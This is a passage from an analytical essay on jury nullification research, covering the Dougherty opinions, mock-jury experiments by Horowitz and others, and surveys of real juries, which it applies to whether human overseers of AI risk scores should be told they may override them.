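### Who changes their behaviour after a notice?

Bazelon argued that a judge's silence about this power restrains the wrong jurors. A prejudiced juror, he suggested, will ignore the law without permission. The juror most likely to obey a judge who says the law leaves no choice is the conscientious one, who would think carefully about whether the defendant deserves blame. If so, telling jurors about the power should mostly add decisions by the people we would trust to make them.

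A made-up example shows how this would look among AI overseers. Suppose an agency has 100 reviewers. Five are prejudiced and each make 10 improper overrides a year, whether or not they are told they may override the system. The other 95 are conscientious and each make one proper override a year, or three if they are told. Telling everyone raises total overrides from 145 to 335, which could alarm a manager, but improper overrides stay at 50, so their share falls from 34% to 15%.

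One possible problem with this is that people don't divide neatly into the prejudiced and the conscientious. Diamond imagines a juror in the trial of someone who murdered a doctor at an abortion clinic. The juror believes that abortion is murder, but rejects killing as a form of protest and fully intends to follow the law. If the judge invites the jury to consult its conscience, this juror may feel authorised to acquit. Diamond adds that instructions often mention the conscience of the community, and that people tend to overestimate how many others share their views. Many overseers could similarly have a mild dislike of some group that they keep in check as long as they think the rules require it.

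The other problem is that conscientiousness protects against abuse much better than against overuse. Sincerity counts for a lot in a moral judgement, but an overseer who thinks the AI has misread a scan has to be right about the scan. In the made-up agency, all 190 extra overrides could be well meant and still leave the public worse off, as the lower threshold did in the earlier worked example when all errors counted equally. Bazelon did not need to consider this because nobody in *Dougherty* disputed the facts.

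Bazelon expected some abuse, but he saw no reason to think that jurors would make "rampantly abusive use" of the power. He argued that the whole system depends on trusting jurors, and that if this trust is misplaced, the courts have bigger problems than nullification. This is a fair point against someone who trusts jurors with everything else, but it is less persuasive for AI, since an agency may have bought the software because it didn't fully trust its staff's unaided judgement.

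Bazelon also thought that juries are unlikely to acquit defendants who seem dangerous, whether or not a judge has told them that they can. He acknowledged that this check fails when jurors don't see the danger, and that bigoted juries had acquitted white people who attacked Black people. He blamed the prejudice for those acquittals, and thought it better to expose it than to pretend that jurors lacked the power. That seems right, but exposing the prejudice would do little for future victims if telling jurors about their power made such acquittals more common. Bazelon doubted that it would, and noted that neither he nor the majority had any data.

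### Spillover to other rules

On its face, an instruction that permits only acquittals should not harm any defendant, and Bazelon relied on this point. Such an instruction would give no support to a juror determined to convict an unpopular defendant.

Hreno disagrees. Jurors who hear that one of the judge's instructions is optional may reasonably wonder whether the others are too, including those to presume innocence, ignore inadmissible evidence, and hold nothing against a defendant who chooses not to testify. They could then convict someone on weak evidence because the alleged crime disgusts them. Diamond raises the same possibility, and both cite a mock-jury experiment in support.

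A similar spillover could happen with AI. A Colorado worker who reads that the score is optional might become less strict about following the state law that requires an investigation of every clear report of sexual abuse. But the risk is probably smaller than in a courtroom, where the same judge gives all the instructions, because an agency can easily explain that workers must follow the law even though the score is optional.

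### Candour without an invitation

Bazelon called the majority's position a "deliberate lack of candor". If officials owe the truth to people they ask to make grave decisions, hiding the power is wrong even if it produces slightly better verdicts. He added that concealment also does practical harm, because lawmakers learn from acquittals what the public thinks of a law, as they did during Prohibition. Developers can similarly learn from overrides if overseers feel free to make them.

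Michael Dann, a judge who had led jury reform in Arizona, later argued for candour. According to Diamond's reply to him, Dann proposed that judges tell jurors in every criminal trial that they may acquit on grounds of conscience once they have considered the evidence and the law. The judge would also urge caution if the prosecution had proved guilt, which would mildly discourage jurors from using the power.

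Diamond agreed with about half of this. She thought it unconscionable for judges to lie to jurors, and wanted them to stop saying "must". Judges could say only that jurors have to agree on guilt beyond a reasonable doubt before they convict. But she did not want judges to tell jurors about the power, because she worried that jurors would overuse it, treat unpopular defendants more harshly, and decide similar cases differently depending on their consciences. She would let defence lawyers argue for nullification instead. They could raise it only when it suited the case, and jurors would hear it as one side's argument.

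Diamond's example is the trial of Leroy Reed, a man with a mental disability who had a gun in breach of his parole. A film crew recorded the jury's deliberations. The judge let the defence argue for nullification, and the jury acquitted after a long struggle. The last juror agreed only with great difficulty. Diamond suspects that an instruction from the judge would have made agreeing easier for him, and she seems glad that it was hard. Her view is close to Leventhal's on the threshold and Bazelon's on honesty. But this is only one case, and the filmmakers chose it because it looked like a good candidate for nullification.

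In AI oversight, her compromise would rule out telling overseers "You must follow the score" where that is untrue, but would allow saying nothing about their power to override it. It is harder to find an equivalent of the defence lawyer. The nearest might be a patient, a benefit claimant or a colleague who contests a particular output and reminds the overseer that they can change it. But many people affected by AI decisions don't know that a system was involved, so in practice nobody would give the reminder.

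Dorfman and Iijima (1995), in *Fictions, Fault, and Forgiveness*, give a different reason for telling jurors about the power. They argue that juries already nullify in ordinary trials but can't admit it. Jurors who feel that a conviction would be unjust, but believe they aren't allowed to show mercy, end up arguing about the credibility of a witness none of them really doubts. An explicit instruction would let them discuss what is bothering them, including their biases. Dorfman and Iijima also consider having the jury decide first whether the defendant did it, and then separately whether a conviction would serve justice.

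That idea transfers well to override forms, which could ask "Is the score wrong?" and then "Is there another reason not to follow it?" Without the second question, a caseworker who accepts the score but thinks an investigation would hurt the family has to pretend to disagree about the risk to override it. Bushell's Case shows the difficulty of combining both questions in one decision. As Harlan read it, courts could not punish those jurors partly because nobody could prove that they had defied the law rather than seen the evidence differently. A two-part form won't stop people from lying about their reasons, but it lets honest overseers record their real ones.

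### Burdens, direction and review

Leventhal also argued that telling jurors about the power would be bad for them. Jurors who know only that they can be lenient may still feel that they convict because the law requires it. If the judge says they may set the law aside, a conviction becomes their own choice, which the D.C. Circuit majority thought an "extreme burden" to place on people who had not volunteered. Jurors who convicted a popular defendant could also no longer tell their neighbours that they were only following instructions.

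The argument that telling people about a power burdens them with responsibility applies poorly to most overseers, because they generally take the job voluntarily and for pay, and taking responsibility is most of its purpose. Many people would be glad to take away the excuse "I was only following the score." But the burden is real for a reviewer with 40 seconds per case. Telling that reviewer they may override the system makes them easier to blame for a missed error without making the error easier to spot. Some reviewers will respond by overriding whenever they are nervous, and others by agreeing with everything.

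The majority also worried that juries, which usually had to be unanimous, would deadlock if they had to agree on values as well as facts. This concern applies to teams like those in Colorado but not to the many overseers who work alone.

Bazelon could say that a notice to jurors permits only mercy, but a notice to AI overseers also lets them be harsher than the system recommends. His point about dangerous defendants suggests that the extra overrides may mostly be cautious ones, a possibility he did not have to consider. Overseers who fear a visible disaster will hesitate to release a defendant whom the system rates as dangerous, but may happily detain one whom it rates as safe, because nobody will see that mistake.

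However, agencies can have several checks on misuse. A supervisor can often reverse an override or retrain the person who made it. This considerably weakens the case for silence, which Leventhal defended as the only check he thought the courts had.

### What each side predicts

Neither judge was thinking about AI, so applying their views to it takes some extrapolation. The table compares overseers who receive a plain notice of their authority with overseers who have the same authority but are not told about it.

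| What to measure | If Leventhal is right | If Bazelon is right |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Clear rise, even in routine cases | Modest rise, mostly in cases with a strong reason to override |
| Share of overrides that are wrong | Rises | Stays level or falls |
| Overseers who already knew of the power | Also override more, because the notice signals approval | Hardly change |
| Matched files that differ only in an improper detail | Unequal treatment grows | Unequal treatment does not grow |
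| Cases where a wrong override could cause obvious harm | Overrides rise here too | Little or no rise |
| Final error cost | Rises | Falls |

The row on overseers who already knew they had the power is especially useful, because a change in their behaviour would suggest that the notice works as approval and not only as information. The row on matched files tests the stronger form of the chaos hypothesis, that people use the power for worse reasons as well as more often.

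A mixed result is quite likely. Overseers might override the system more often, and a larger share of their overrides might be wrong, while they treat matched files no more unequally than before. Leventhal would then be right about how often people use the power, and Bazelon about why they use it. The notice would have led overseers to overuse the power in good faith. Neither opinion offers guidance on whether to keep a notice with that effect.

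A notice may also make no difference to how overseers behave. That would remove Leventhal's main objection to notices without showing that they do any good. Honesty would then be enough to justify a notice, since giving one would have almost no downside.

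## What happened when mock jurors were told they could set the law aside?

Some notices make no difference. The psychologist Irwin Horowitz found one in 1985, in an experiment that became the model for many later ones. He divided 270 people into 45 juries of six. Each jury listened to a recording of one of three criminal trials, heard one of three versions of the judge's instructions, and then deliberated.

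The standard instructions, from Ohio, did not mention nullification. In the mild version, from Maryland, the judge told jurors that they could accept or reject what he said about the law. In the explicit version, he told them that they had the final authority to decide whether to apply a law to the defendant, and that it was proper to consider the community's feelings and their own conscience. He also said that nothing would bar them from acquitting if the law would produce an unjust result.

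The evidence of guilt was strong in all three trials. A robber had killed a grocery store owner. A nurse had hastened the death of a patient with terminal cancer to end the patient's suffering. A drunk young man had killed a pedestrian with his car, and the jury had to decide whether he had deliberately ignored warnings that he was in no condition to drive. The table compares the results for each notice with those for the standard instructions, using figures from Horowitz and colleagues and from Diamond.

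| Trial | Maryland instruction | Explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Murder during a robbery | No difference | No difference |
| Mercy killing by a nurse | No difference | More acquittals |
| Fatal drunk driving | No difference | Harsher verdicts, with more convictions on the most serious charge |

The murder trial weakens Leventhal's speed-limit argument in *Dougherty*, because jurors with explicit permission to acquit did not start acquitting robbers. The drunk-driving trial is evidence against Bazelon's assumption that an instruction permitting only acquittals could not hurt a defendant, and Hreno and Diamond cite this experiment against him.

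Diamond argues that the instruction released jurors from their ordinary sense of legal obligation, so they felt free to be harsh as well as merciful. Horowitz and colleagues argue that the juries followed what the community would want, even though the law made it rather difficult to convict the driver on the most serious charge. Both explanations fit the verdicts. Under either one, some jurors punished a man more severely than they otherwise would have, using a power that nobody had offered them. Even if they were sincere, that is closer to abuse than to overuse.

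Juries given the explicit instruction also spent less time discussing the evidence and more time discussing their own experiences, their ideas of justice and the instruction itself. This may not matter in a mercy killing case where everyone agrees on the facts. But a human overseer of an AI system who reacted the same way would override more readily and, by paying less attention to the evidence, would also become worse at spotting errors.

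These results come from only 45 juries, an average of five for each of the nine combinations of trial and instruction. With groups that small, even a change from one acquittal in five to four in five would not be statistically significant on a simple count of verdicts. Horowitz also used a graded verdict score, which can pick up smaller changes, but the finding of "no difference" in the murder trial still rules out only a very large difference.

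Diamond also points out that the experiment could not show whether the instruction makes jurors convict on weaker proof, because the evidence in the murder trial was so strong that almost every jury would have convicted anyway.

### Notice or encouragement?

The failure of the Maryland instruction doesn't show that telling people about their power is harmless. According to Diamond, the juries who heard it seemed hardly aware that they could nullify. The instruction left them no better informed, much like overseers who click past a paragraph of policy.

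The explicit instruction has the opposite problem, since it does much more than inform jurors. The judge also invites them to consult their feelings and assures them that nothing prevents them from setting the law aside. An equivalent message on the caseworker's screen would be closer to "Override it whenever you think it right" than to "You may override it".

Later researchers kept using similar wording. For *Juror Decision Making and Euthanasia*, Scott, Bell and colleagues (2022) paid 618 people in the United States a dollar each to read a murder case online. In the case, an elderly man is in hospital with severe burns, in extreme pain and with at most three months to live, and his wife, a friend or his doctor kills him. A member of staff sees it happen and the killer confesses. Of the participants explicitly told they could set the law aside, 30% voted not guilty, compared with 15% of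 the others. If the two groups were about the same size, the true difference is probably between 8 and 22 percentage points.

Acquittals doubled with the instruction, but 70% of the mock jurors who received it still voted to convict. Some of them were judging a killing that was harder to forgive, because the researchers also varied how the man died. Only 10% of participants acquitted a defendant who had smashed the man's head in, compared with 31% for a lethal injection.

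But the comparison group read that it was their duty to accept the judge's instructions, that they could not apply their own idea of what the law should be, and that they must not let sympathy or prejudice influence them. The experiment therefore compared something close to encouragement with an instruction to comply. A plain notice and silence differ less, so comparing them would probably have produced a smaller gap, though nobody can tell from these figures how much smaller.

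In the 2017 experiment that Scott and colleagues built on, Peter-Hagene and Bottoms checked what their mock jurors thought the judge had told them. Of those who had heard only standard instructions, 27 (42%) reported that he had told them to rely on their conscience. The main results hardly changed when the researchers counted these people as having received the notice. Overseers who have heard nothing about their authority may likewise have formed a belief about it, and some will believe that they have permission to override the AI.

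The milder instructions include the closest match to a plain "You may override it", but their results conflict. In *Jury nullification*, Meissner, Brigham and Pfeifer (2003) showed 240 people a trial in which a non-doctor had helped someone die. Some heard a mild nullification instruction and some a radical one. Scott and colleagues report that both led to fewer guilty verdicts than standard instructions did, with no significant difference between the two. The 1985 result may have differed because Maryland's wording was less clear than this mild instruction, or because 45 juries were too few to reveal a modest effect. Even a low-key notice might therefore change how AI overseers behave, if they understand it.

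### When a lawyer gives the notice and another lawyer objects

In court, real jurors would often hear about nullification from someone with an interest in the verdict. Horowitz (1988) tested this with 144 six-person juries, using the drunk driver case again, a mercy killing by a male nurse, and a case of illegal gun possession based on the trial of Leroy Reed. He varied whether the judge gave the explicit instruction and whether the defence lawyer made a thinly veiled plea for nullification. In some versions, the prosecutor then forcefully reminded the jurors that they had to follow the law whatever they felt.

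Telling juries that they could set the law aside made them more lenient towards the nurse and the man with the gun but harsher on the drunk driver, whether the judge or the defence lawyer told them. As Diamond points out, the lawyer's plea had a weaker effect than the judge's instruction, which supports Leventhal's idea that notice from a judge conveys approval as well as information. Diamond also notes that the driver did worse whoever raised the subject, so a defence lawyer with an unlikeable client would do well not to mention nullification.

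The larger sample makes it less likely that the harsh verdicts were due to chance. But the same researcher reused the same case, so the finding that telling jurors they may set the law aside can make them harsher depends heavily on one imaginary driver. Jurors might have treated another unsympathetic defendant differently.

The prosecutor's reminder weakened the effect of the notice, making jurors less lenient toward the sympathetic defendants and less severe toward the driver. It seems to have raised the threshold for departing from the law without helping jurors tell good reasons from bad ones. Horowitz and colleagues think a similar effect may explain why courts in states with a nullification instruction have not reported chaos, since judges there also remind jurors of their duty to follow the law. That is a reasonable guess, but Maryland's vague wording is another possible reason.

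When a nullification defence succeeded in this experiment, the juries also let the defendant's intent and the outcome of the case affect how much weight they gave the evidence. Horowitz concluded that the notice had "devalued the currency of the evidence". In theory, jurors who nullify accept the facts and then show mercy, which should not change how much weight they give the evidence.

### Does a notice let prejudice in?

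Niedermeier, Horowitz and Kerr (1999), in *Informing Jurors of Their Nullification Power*, ran four experiments with matched cases to test whether telling jurors they may set the law aside leads them to do so for worse reasons. The mock jurors were students and adults eligible for jury service, some of whom came from actual jury rolls.

Three of the experiments involved a doctor on trial for giving a patient blood that nobody had screened for HIV. A tornado had injured many people and cut off the hospital, the patient needed blood at once, and there was no other supply. The patient later died of AIDS. The doctor was clearly guilty under the law, but many people would have done the same.

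The researchers varied the doctor's nationality, gender, and position (the hospital's medical director or a resident, a doctor still in training), and whether the doctor showed remorse. They also varied the penalty, either a $500 fine or 25 years in prison. Half the jurors received standard instructions and half received the explicit nullification instruction, which again made them more lenient.

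Details that should have been irrelevant swayed the jurors. They judged a woman more harshly than a man and a resident more harshly than a director, and were more willing to convict when the penalty was only a fine. Remorse helped the resident but hurt the director. According to Horowitz and colleagues, only one of these biases grew when jurors were told they could set the law aside. Individual jurors favoured the director over the resident more strongly after hearing the instruction, but juries that had deliberated did not.

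The fourth experiment used an ordinary assault case that followed a quarrel in a bar, with nothing unfair about the law. The defendant had a Hispanic name for some jurors and an Anglo name for others. Jurors were more likely to find the Hispanic defendant guilty, and the instruction did not significantly change this bias.

These results are the strongest support in the jury literature for telling people about their powers, but they are less conclusive than they look, because showing that a bias has grown is much harder than showing that it exists. Suppose that jurors convict 50% of one group and 60% of another without a notice, and 40% and 60% with one, so that the gap doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points. An experiment would need about 3,000 individual jurors to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, roughly five times as many as Scott and colleagues recruited. A notice could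 therefore make a bias considerably worse and most experiments would miss it.

Horowitz and colleagues had a different worry, which was that most of the details they had varied could have worked by changing how jurors read the evidence. For example, jurors might assume that a director has more experience than a resident, and that a director's decision to use the blood was therefore more reasonable. Even the ethnic bias might have come from a stereotype about who is prone to violence. Simply liking or disliking someone has no bearing on the facts, and nobody had tested whether a notice gives such feelings more influence.

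*Chaos in the Courtroom Reconsidered* (Horowitz, Kerr and colleagues, 2006) reports an online experiment in which mock jurors considered either a murder for profit or a mercy killing. Some received a nullification instruction, which told them they could set the law aside. The jurors also learned things that affected how much they liked the victim. This information influenced verdicts only when jurors were judging the mercy killing and had received the instruction.

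The jurors' feelings about the victim changed their emotional reactions and their votes, but not how they handled the evidence. Scott and colleagues describe the danger as undeserved leniency towards people whose victims are unsympathetic. Whether the dead person was pleasant is clearly an improper ground for a verdict, and the 2006 paper calls its result the "strongest support to date" for the chaos theory. Horowitz (2008) revised his overall view to match. He still thought that most of the research showed jurors using the power carefully, but he now accepted that emotional information could make their verdicts unpredictable, prejudiced and possibly vindictive.

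The two sets of results are compatible. A notice may leave factual prejudices about as strong as before but let likes and dislikes start to influence decisions, and only when people already doubt that the rule is fair. That would be a much narrower problem than chaos, but it would affect overrides with a moral element, where jurors and AI overseers are most alike. After a notice, for example, a caseworker's decision to spare a family an investigation might depend more on whether the parents were polite on the telephone. However, this is only one experiment, with one way of making a victim more or less likeable.

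### The people who change their verdicts

Bazelon thought a judge's silence especially restrained conscientious jurors, which implies that telling jurors they could set the law aside would mostly affect them. Experiments that measured jurors' attitudes support him only in part. The notice had its largest effect on people already inclined to acquit.

Laird (1997), in *Predicting Juror Decisions*, gave 95 students and members of the public a test of moral reasoning before they watched a staged trial about doctor-assisted suicide. The test separates "autonomous" reasoners, who appeal to conscience and weigh competing considerations, from "heteronomous" ones, who do so less. Autonomous jurors were more likely to favour acquittal, and the nullification instruction, which told jurors they could set the law aside, made them more likely still. Heteronomous jurors rarely favoured acquittal, and the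 instruction made almost no difference to them.

In Peter-Hagene and Bottoms's experiment, also about assisted suicide, supporters of euthanasia were less likely than opponents to vote guilty, and the instruction widened the gap. Scott and colleagues found the same pattern. They also cite a 1991 experiment by Kerwin and Shaffer in which highly authoritarian jurors, who tend to be less accepting of outsiders, relied much more than others on their feelings and biases when they knew about nullification.

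Jurors can legitimately act on their opinions about euthanasia if the judge has invited them to follow their conscience. But that invitation makes two nurses who did the same thing more likely to get different verdicts if one jury contains more supporters of euthanasia than the other. Telling human overseers that they may override an AI system could similarly make the outcome of a case depend more on who was on duty, even if nobody's reasons were improper.

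Emotions seem to explain some of this, in a way that poses a difficulty for defenders of notices. Peter-Hagene and Ratliff (2020), in *When jurors' moral judgments result in jury nullification*, had mock jurors read about a doctor who killed a terminally ill patient at the patient's request. They distinguished moral outrage at the law from moral outrage at the defendant. Nullification is supposed to express outrage at the law, but that outrage linked jurors' attitudes to their verdicts whether or not they had heard the instruction. The instruction encouraged them to rely on outrage at the defendant.

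If that is right, jurors were already using the power well, so the notice added little good use and mainly let anger at the defendant influence verdicts more. That would help explain why the drunk driver fared so badly. But the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the notice affected verdicts, because the researchers could randomly assign the instructions but not the outrage. Jurors who had already decided to convict may have reported more anger to match their verdict.

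### Deciding alone and deciding together

Group discussion seems to have limited some of these effects. Meissner and colleagues recorded people's judgements before and after they talked to each other. Before the discussion, attitudes to euthanasia influenced everyone, whatever instruction they had heard. Afterwards, attitudes mattered less among those given a nullification instruction, which the researchers call curious. Permission to discuss conscience openly may let others challenge it. That would also fit the finding that the notice strengthened bias in favour of the hospital director in individual jurors but not in juries.

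Discussion can't be relied on as a safeguard. Research that Horowitz and colleagues cite found that juries generally show stronger biases than individual jurors do, unless the case is so clear that nearly everyone would convict or nearly everyone would acquit. Still, the difference between deciding in a group and deciding alone matters for AI oversight. The Colorado teams discuss each family before they decide, whereas someone approving an agent's actions on a laptop usually has nobody to talk to. Experiments on people who decided alone, such as Scott and colleagues', are a better guide to how that person might behave.

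### What people do without permission

Not telling people about the power does not stop them from bending a rule they consider unfair, and they may do so by changing their account of the facts. Horowitz and colleagues describe a civil jury experiment by Sommer, Horowitz and Bourgeous that illustrates this, although it did not involve a nullification instruction.

Mock juries heard a case in which a man sued a car maker for a million dollars after a defective fuel filter caused an explosion that killed his wife. The company had recalled the car and repeatedly tried to reach the owner, so both sides shared the blame. Some juries had to reduce the award in proportion to the man's share of the blame. They put that share at 40% on average, and none found him blameless. Other juries heard the same evidence but had to apply a stricter rule, under which a plaintiff with any blame gets nothing. These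 juries put his share at 26%, and 45% of them found him blameless. More than half of the rest found him partly to blame but awarded him money anyway, in breach of the rule.

In nearly every jury that acquitted the defendant, a juror had said aloud that the rule was unfair. The jurors then focused on evidence that supported the verdict they wanted and ignored evidence that made it hard to justify.

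Something similar may explain why mock jurors in the blood-transfusion case were less willing to convict when the penalty was severe, although the penalty has no bearing on whether somebody broke the law. Dorfman and Iijima had predicted this kind of behavior, arguing that jurors who can't admit to mercy will dispute the evidence instead.

Some of the overriding that follows a notice may therefore replace hidden overriding that was already happening. A manager who compared override rates before and after a notice would miss this, because a worker who switched from quietly adjusting the facts to openly overriding the score would be counted as a new override. Dorfman and Iijima hoped that a notice would make fact-finding more honest, but this remains unproven. The 1988 juries that heard about nullification still let their sympathies affect how they judged the evidence, while sympathies had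 no such effect in the 2006 experiment.

### How far mock trials can be trusted

These experiments did not fully support either judge in *Dougherty*. In the robbery and bar-fight cases, the explicit instruction did not produce more of the casual acquittals that Leventhal feared. Bazelon was right that jurors would use the power selectively, where the law seemed too harsh, and that they would not let a dangerous man go. But he underestimated how easily jurors would take permission to be merciful as permission to be severe, and he gave too little thought to people who are fair-minded until they dislike someone.

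This conclusion rests on a narrow range of cases. Most of the experiments used a mercy killing or an assisted suicide, where many people already doubt the law. The effect of telling jurors they could set the law aside is easy to detect in such cases, but it is hard to know how large it would be in others. Jurors might show a different mixture of mercy and anger in a drug or tax fraud case.

Race is a more serious omission. Bigoted acquittals of white defendants are the classic example of nullification at its worst, yet Diamond points out that none of the four 1999 experiments examined race. Comparing one Hispanic name with one Anglo name in a bar fight case is a start, but it cannot rule out her worry that telling jurors they can set the law aside brings more mercy for sympathetic white defendants and little or none for anyone else.

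Some participants may also have been careless because no real defendant was at stake. Scott and colleagues' participants took just under 16 minutes on average, including several questionnaires, and the researchers did not check whether they had understood the instructions. If some participants skimmed the instructions, the effect on people who read the notice could be larger than the measured effect.

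Each mock juror judged only one case, so these experiments also can't show how people would respond to seeing the same notice with each of hundreds of decisions. The notice might stop influencing them within a week, or overriding once without discomfort might make it easier to do again.

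## Do real jurors know of this power, and how often do they use it?

Mock jurors learn about nullification when a researcher tells them. In *Dougherty*, Judge Leventhal assumed that real jurors know about it without being told, and his argument for not telling them depends heavily on that assumption. David Brody and Craig Rivera tested it in a survey of people in New York State, published in 1997. According to Horowitz and colleagues, no more than 5% of adults eligible for jury service knew about the power.

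Clay Conrad's *Jury Nullification: The Evolution of a Doctrine* (1998) reports that the survey asked eight questions about jurors' rights and powers. Only 6% of the college students who took part answered all eight correctly, and nobody in a smaller random sample did. Someone could know about nullification and still get another question wrong, so the true share who know about it may be higher than 5%. But it would have to be ten times higher for Leventhal to be right about even half of jurors.

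A 1998 National Law Journal survey seems to point the other way. Horowitz and colleagues report that three-quarters of respondents said they would do what they thought right, whatever the judge told them. The two results are compatible because Brody and Rivera asked what jurors are allowed to do, while the Journal asked what people would do. Someone can intend to follow their conscience without knowing that an acquittal would be final and that nobody could punish them for it. Telling a pollster that you would follow your conscience is also easier than doing so after a judge says the law leaves you no choice.

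Conrad describes jurors who convicted because they thought they had to. Roswell Gilbert, 75, shot his wife, who had Alzheimer's disease and had begged people to end her life. A Florida jury convicted him of first-degree murder, and one juror said afterwards, "We had no choice. The law does not allow for sympathy." In another case, a federal jury convicted a brother and sister of resisting marshals who had come looking for someone else. Five of the jurors later swore they had believed the pair were innocent and had voted to convict only because of the judge's instructions.

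Conrad, a lawyer who wants jurors to know about the power, chose these cases to support his argument. Still, they illustrate the fear in Judge Bazelon's dissent that silence mostly restrains conscientious people. They also suggest a mistake an agency could make with AI. If it asks its caseworkers whether they would override a score they believed was wrong, most will probably say yes, including some who don't know that they may.

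### How often juries nullify

Juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, so nobody can count nullifications directly. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided cases that went to a jury. Judge and jury agreed in roughly three-quarters of the trials, and when they disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. But a lenient jury hasn't necessarily nullified, since it may just have found a witness less convincing than the judge did.

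*Nullification at Work* (Hannaford-Agor and Hans, 2003) added the jurors' own views, using surveys from 372 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Judges and jurors rated the strength of the evidence, and jurors also rated the fairness of the law from 1 to 7. To identify possible nullification, the researchers looked for trials in which the evidence was strong, the jury acquitted on most charges or failed to agree (a "hung" jury), and the jurors thought the law was relatively unfair. They did not ask jurors directly whether they had disregarded the law, because an honest yes could have given grounds for an appeal and few people would have admitted it.

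| Who rated the evidence | Trials with strong prosecution evidence | Jury mostly acquitted or hung | Possible nullifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury | 53 | 5 | 2 |
| The judge | 126 | 30 | 7 |

The two rows contain nine different candidates, or 2.4% of the trials, and most of them look doubtful. The two in the first row were a drug case in which the jurors did not find the police evidence very believable and a sexual assault case in which the judge thought the evidence favoured the defence. In all seven cases in the second row, the jurors considered the evidence more ambiguous than the judge did. Hannaford-Agor and Hans also studied the 46 juries that hung on at least one charge. Concerns about fairness played some part in 12 of them, but were the only apparent cause in 3.

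This method could miss some nullifications. In the car-maker experiment, mock jurors who disliked a legal rule changed their account of the facts to avoid applying it. If real jurors did the same, they would rate the evidence as weak, and the method would not count their trials. A very generous estimate would include all 30 trials in which the jury did not convict despite evidence that the judge considered strong, or about 8% of the total, though many of these were probably ordinary disagreements about the evidence.

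Nullification therefore seems to be uncommon, but this doesn't prove that jurors are restrained. The average jury rated the fairness of the law at 5.7 out of 7, so most had little reason to nullify it. The study also measured how often jurors use the power when judges don't mention it, so we can't infer from it how often they would use it if judges did.

### Nullification or honest doubt?

Even people in the same jury room can disagree about whether a juror is nullifying. In *United States v. Thomas* (1997), which Hannaford-Agor and Hans describe, a judge removed the only Black juror, who had refused to convict, from the trial of several Black defendants on drug charges. Some of the other jurors thought he opposed the drug laws, while others thought he doubted the evidence. The remaining eleven convicted most of the defendants, but the appeals court overturned the verdicts. It held that a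 judge must not remove a juror during deliberations if there is any possibility that a complaint about the juror arises from his or her view of the evidence.

In 2001 the California Supreme Court upheld the removal of a juror who told the judge that he would not convict a man of unlawful sex with a minor, a misdemeanour in that case, and "stain" his record for life. A juror with the same objection who had claimed to doubt a witness would probably have kept his seat. *Jury Nullification: Don't Ask, Don't Tell?* argues that having to hide such intentions damages trust between judges and juries. It also makes the evidence about nullification less reliable, since jurors who nullify have good reason to say they had doubts. Similarly, if an agency disciplines staff for overriding a score on moral grounds but not for disputing its accuracy, staff will probably record many moral objections as disputes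 about accuracy.

Sometimes the two motives are hard to separate even in principle. *Beyond Law and Fact* (2025) describes how some courts bar defence arguments about police officers' credibility, treating them as invitations to nullify. A juror who disbelieves an officer because of what police have done in the neighbourhood may be protesting, but may also be making a sensible judgement about a witness. Similarly, a caseworker may discount a risk score because it draws on records from an agency they distrust. That could be a factual correction or a grudge, depending on how unreliable the records are.

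Jurors are occasionally frank about their votes after a trial. On CAFE, a legal commentary site, a former federal prosecutor recalls talking to a hung jury after the trial of a Gambino crime family boss. About half the jurors wanted to convict. The rest also thought the defendant was guilty, but objected to the government trying him again and again.

### States that tell jurors something

The states known for telling jurors about this power tell them much less than their reputations suggest, so they are a weak test of whether telling jurors causes chaos.

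Maryland judges used to tell jurors that the law was not binding on them. The same wording had no detectable effect in Horowitz's 1985 experiment. In the early 1980s, the state's highest court limited the jury's role in deciding the law to settling genuine disputes about what the law of the crime means. Indiana's constitution still gives criminal juries the right to determine the law, but the state's supreme court held in 2003 that this right does not entitle them to disregard the law.

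A 2012 New Hampshire law requires courts to let the defence inform jurors of their right to judge the facts and how the law applies to those facts. Supporters hoped jurors would then be told openly about nullification. But in *State v. Paul* (2014), the state's supreme court ruled that the law gives defendants no right to have juries told that they may nullify. Under that reading, the defence may tell jurors about their ordinary role of applying the law to the facts.

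Attempts to go further have mostly failed. The Fully Informed Jury Association, founded in 1989, campaigned for laws requiring judges to tell jurors about the power. By the time Conrad wrote, legislators had introduced bills in more than a dozen states and passed none. In 2002, 78% of South Dakota voters rejected an amendment that would have let defendants argue the merits of the law to the jury. Many people apparently want to follow their own conscience as jurors but don't want the law to invite others to.

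Nobody seems to have good figures on whether juries in Maryland, Indiana or New Hampshire acquit unusually often. Even a reliable comparison of acquittal rates would prove little, because states differ in their crimes, police and the cases that prosecutors take to trial. In the Bronx, for example, juries acquitted 43.6% of Black felony defendants in 1995 and 39.1% in 1996, and some commentators saw this as nullification on grounds of race. Horowitz and colleagues call that conclusion unwarranted because nobody had ruled out other causes, such as jurors' opinions of the police.

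### Racist acquittals in the South

The most serious evidence that juries abuse this power comes from the American South, where all-white juries acquitted white people accused of killing Black people and civil rights workers, sometimes despite very strong evidence. These acquittals were clearly abuse, because the jurors were protecting people of their own race rather than objecting to an unjust law.

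Conrad doesn't deny that this happened, but he argues that juries have taken the blame for a whole system. Most lynchings never came before a jury. Between 1900 and 1930, only 0.8% of lynchings led to a conviction. In 1918, mobs killed 63 Black people and 4 white men, and prosecutors brought only two cases to trial. Police often failed to investigate, and some helped the mob.

A lynching outside the South, in Coatesville, Pennsylvania, shows how this could affect a trial. In 1911 a crowd of nearly 4,000 took Zachariah Walker, a Black man who had killed a local police officer, from his hospital bed and burned him to death. The sheriff had let people know he would not interfere. After a national outcry, the state held more than a dozen trials, and all ended in acquittal. But even an honest jury might have acquitted the defendant in the case that a state prosecutor called the strongest. The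 evidence consisted of a confession that the defendant had withdrawn and a shaky identification by another of the accused, and the deputy who had been guarding Walker could not, or would not, identify the defendant.

This is a good argument for sharing the blame, but it doesn't clear the juries. Some prosecutors probably brought no charges because they expected local jurors to acquit, as Conrad acknowledges. In those cases prejudiced jurors protected the killers without hearing the evidence. His point that courts kept Black people off juries is stronger, since a jury drawn from the whole community might have decided differently.

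Byron De La Beckwith's trials for the murder of the civil rights leader Medgar Evers suggest that it mattered who was on the jury. The first two, in 1964, ended in hung juries. Conrad writes that around the time of the third, in 1994, De La Beckwith distributed literature that encouraged nullification and appealed to racism. The jury convicted him. Better evidence and thirty years of social change may also explain the conviction.

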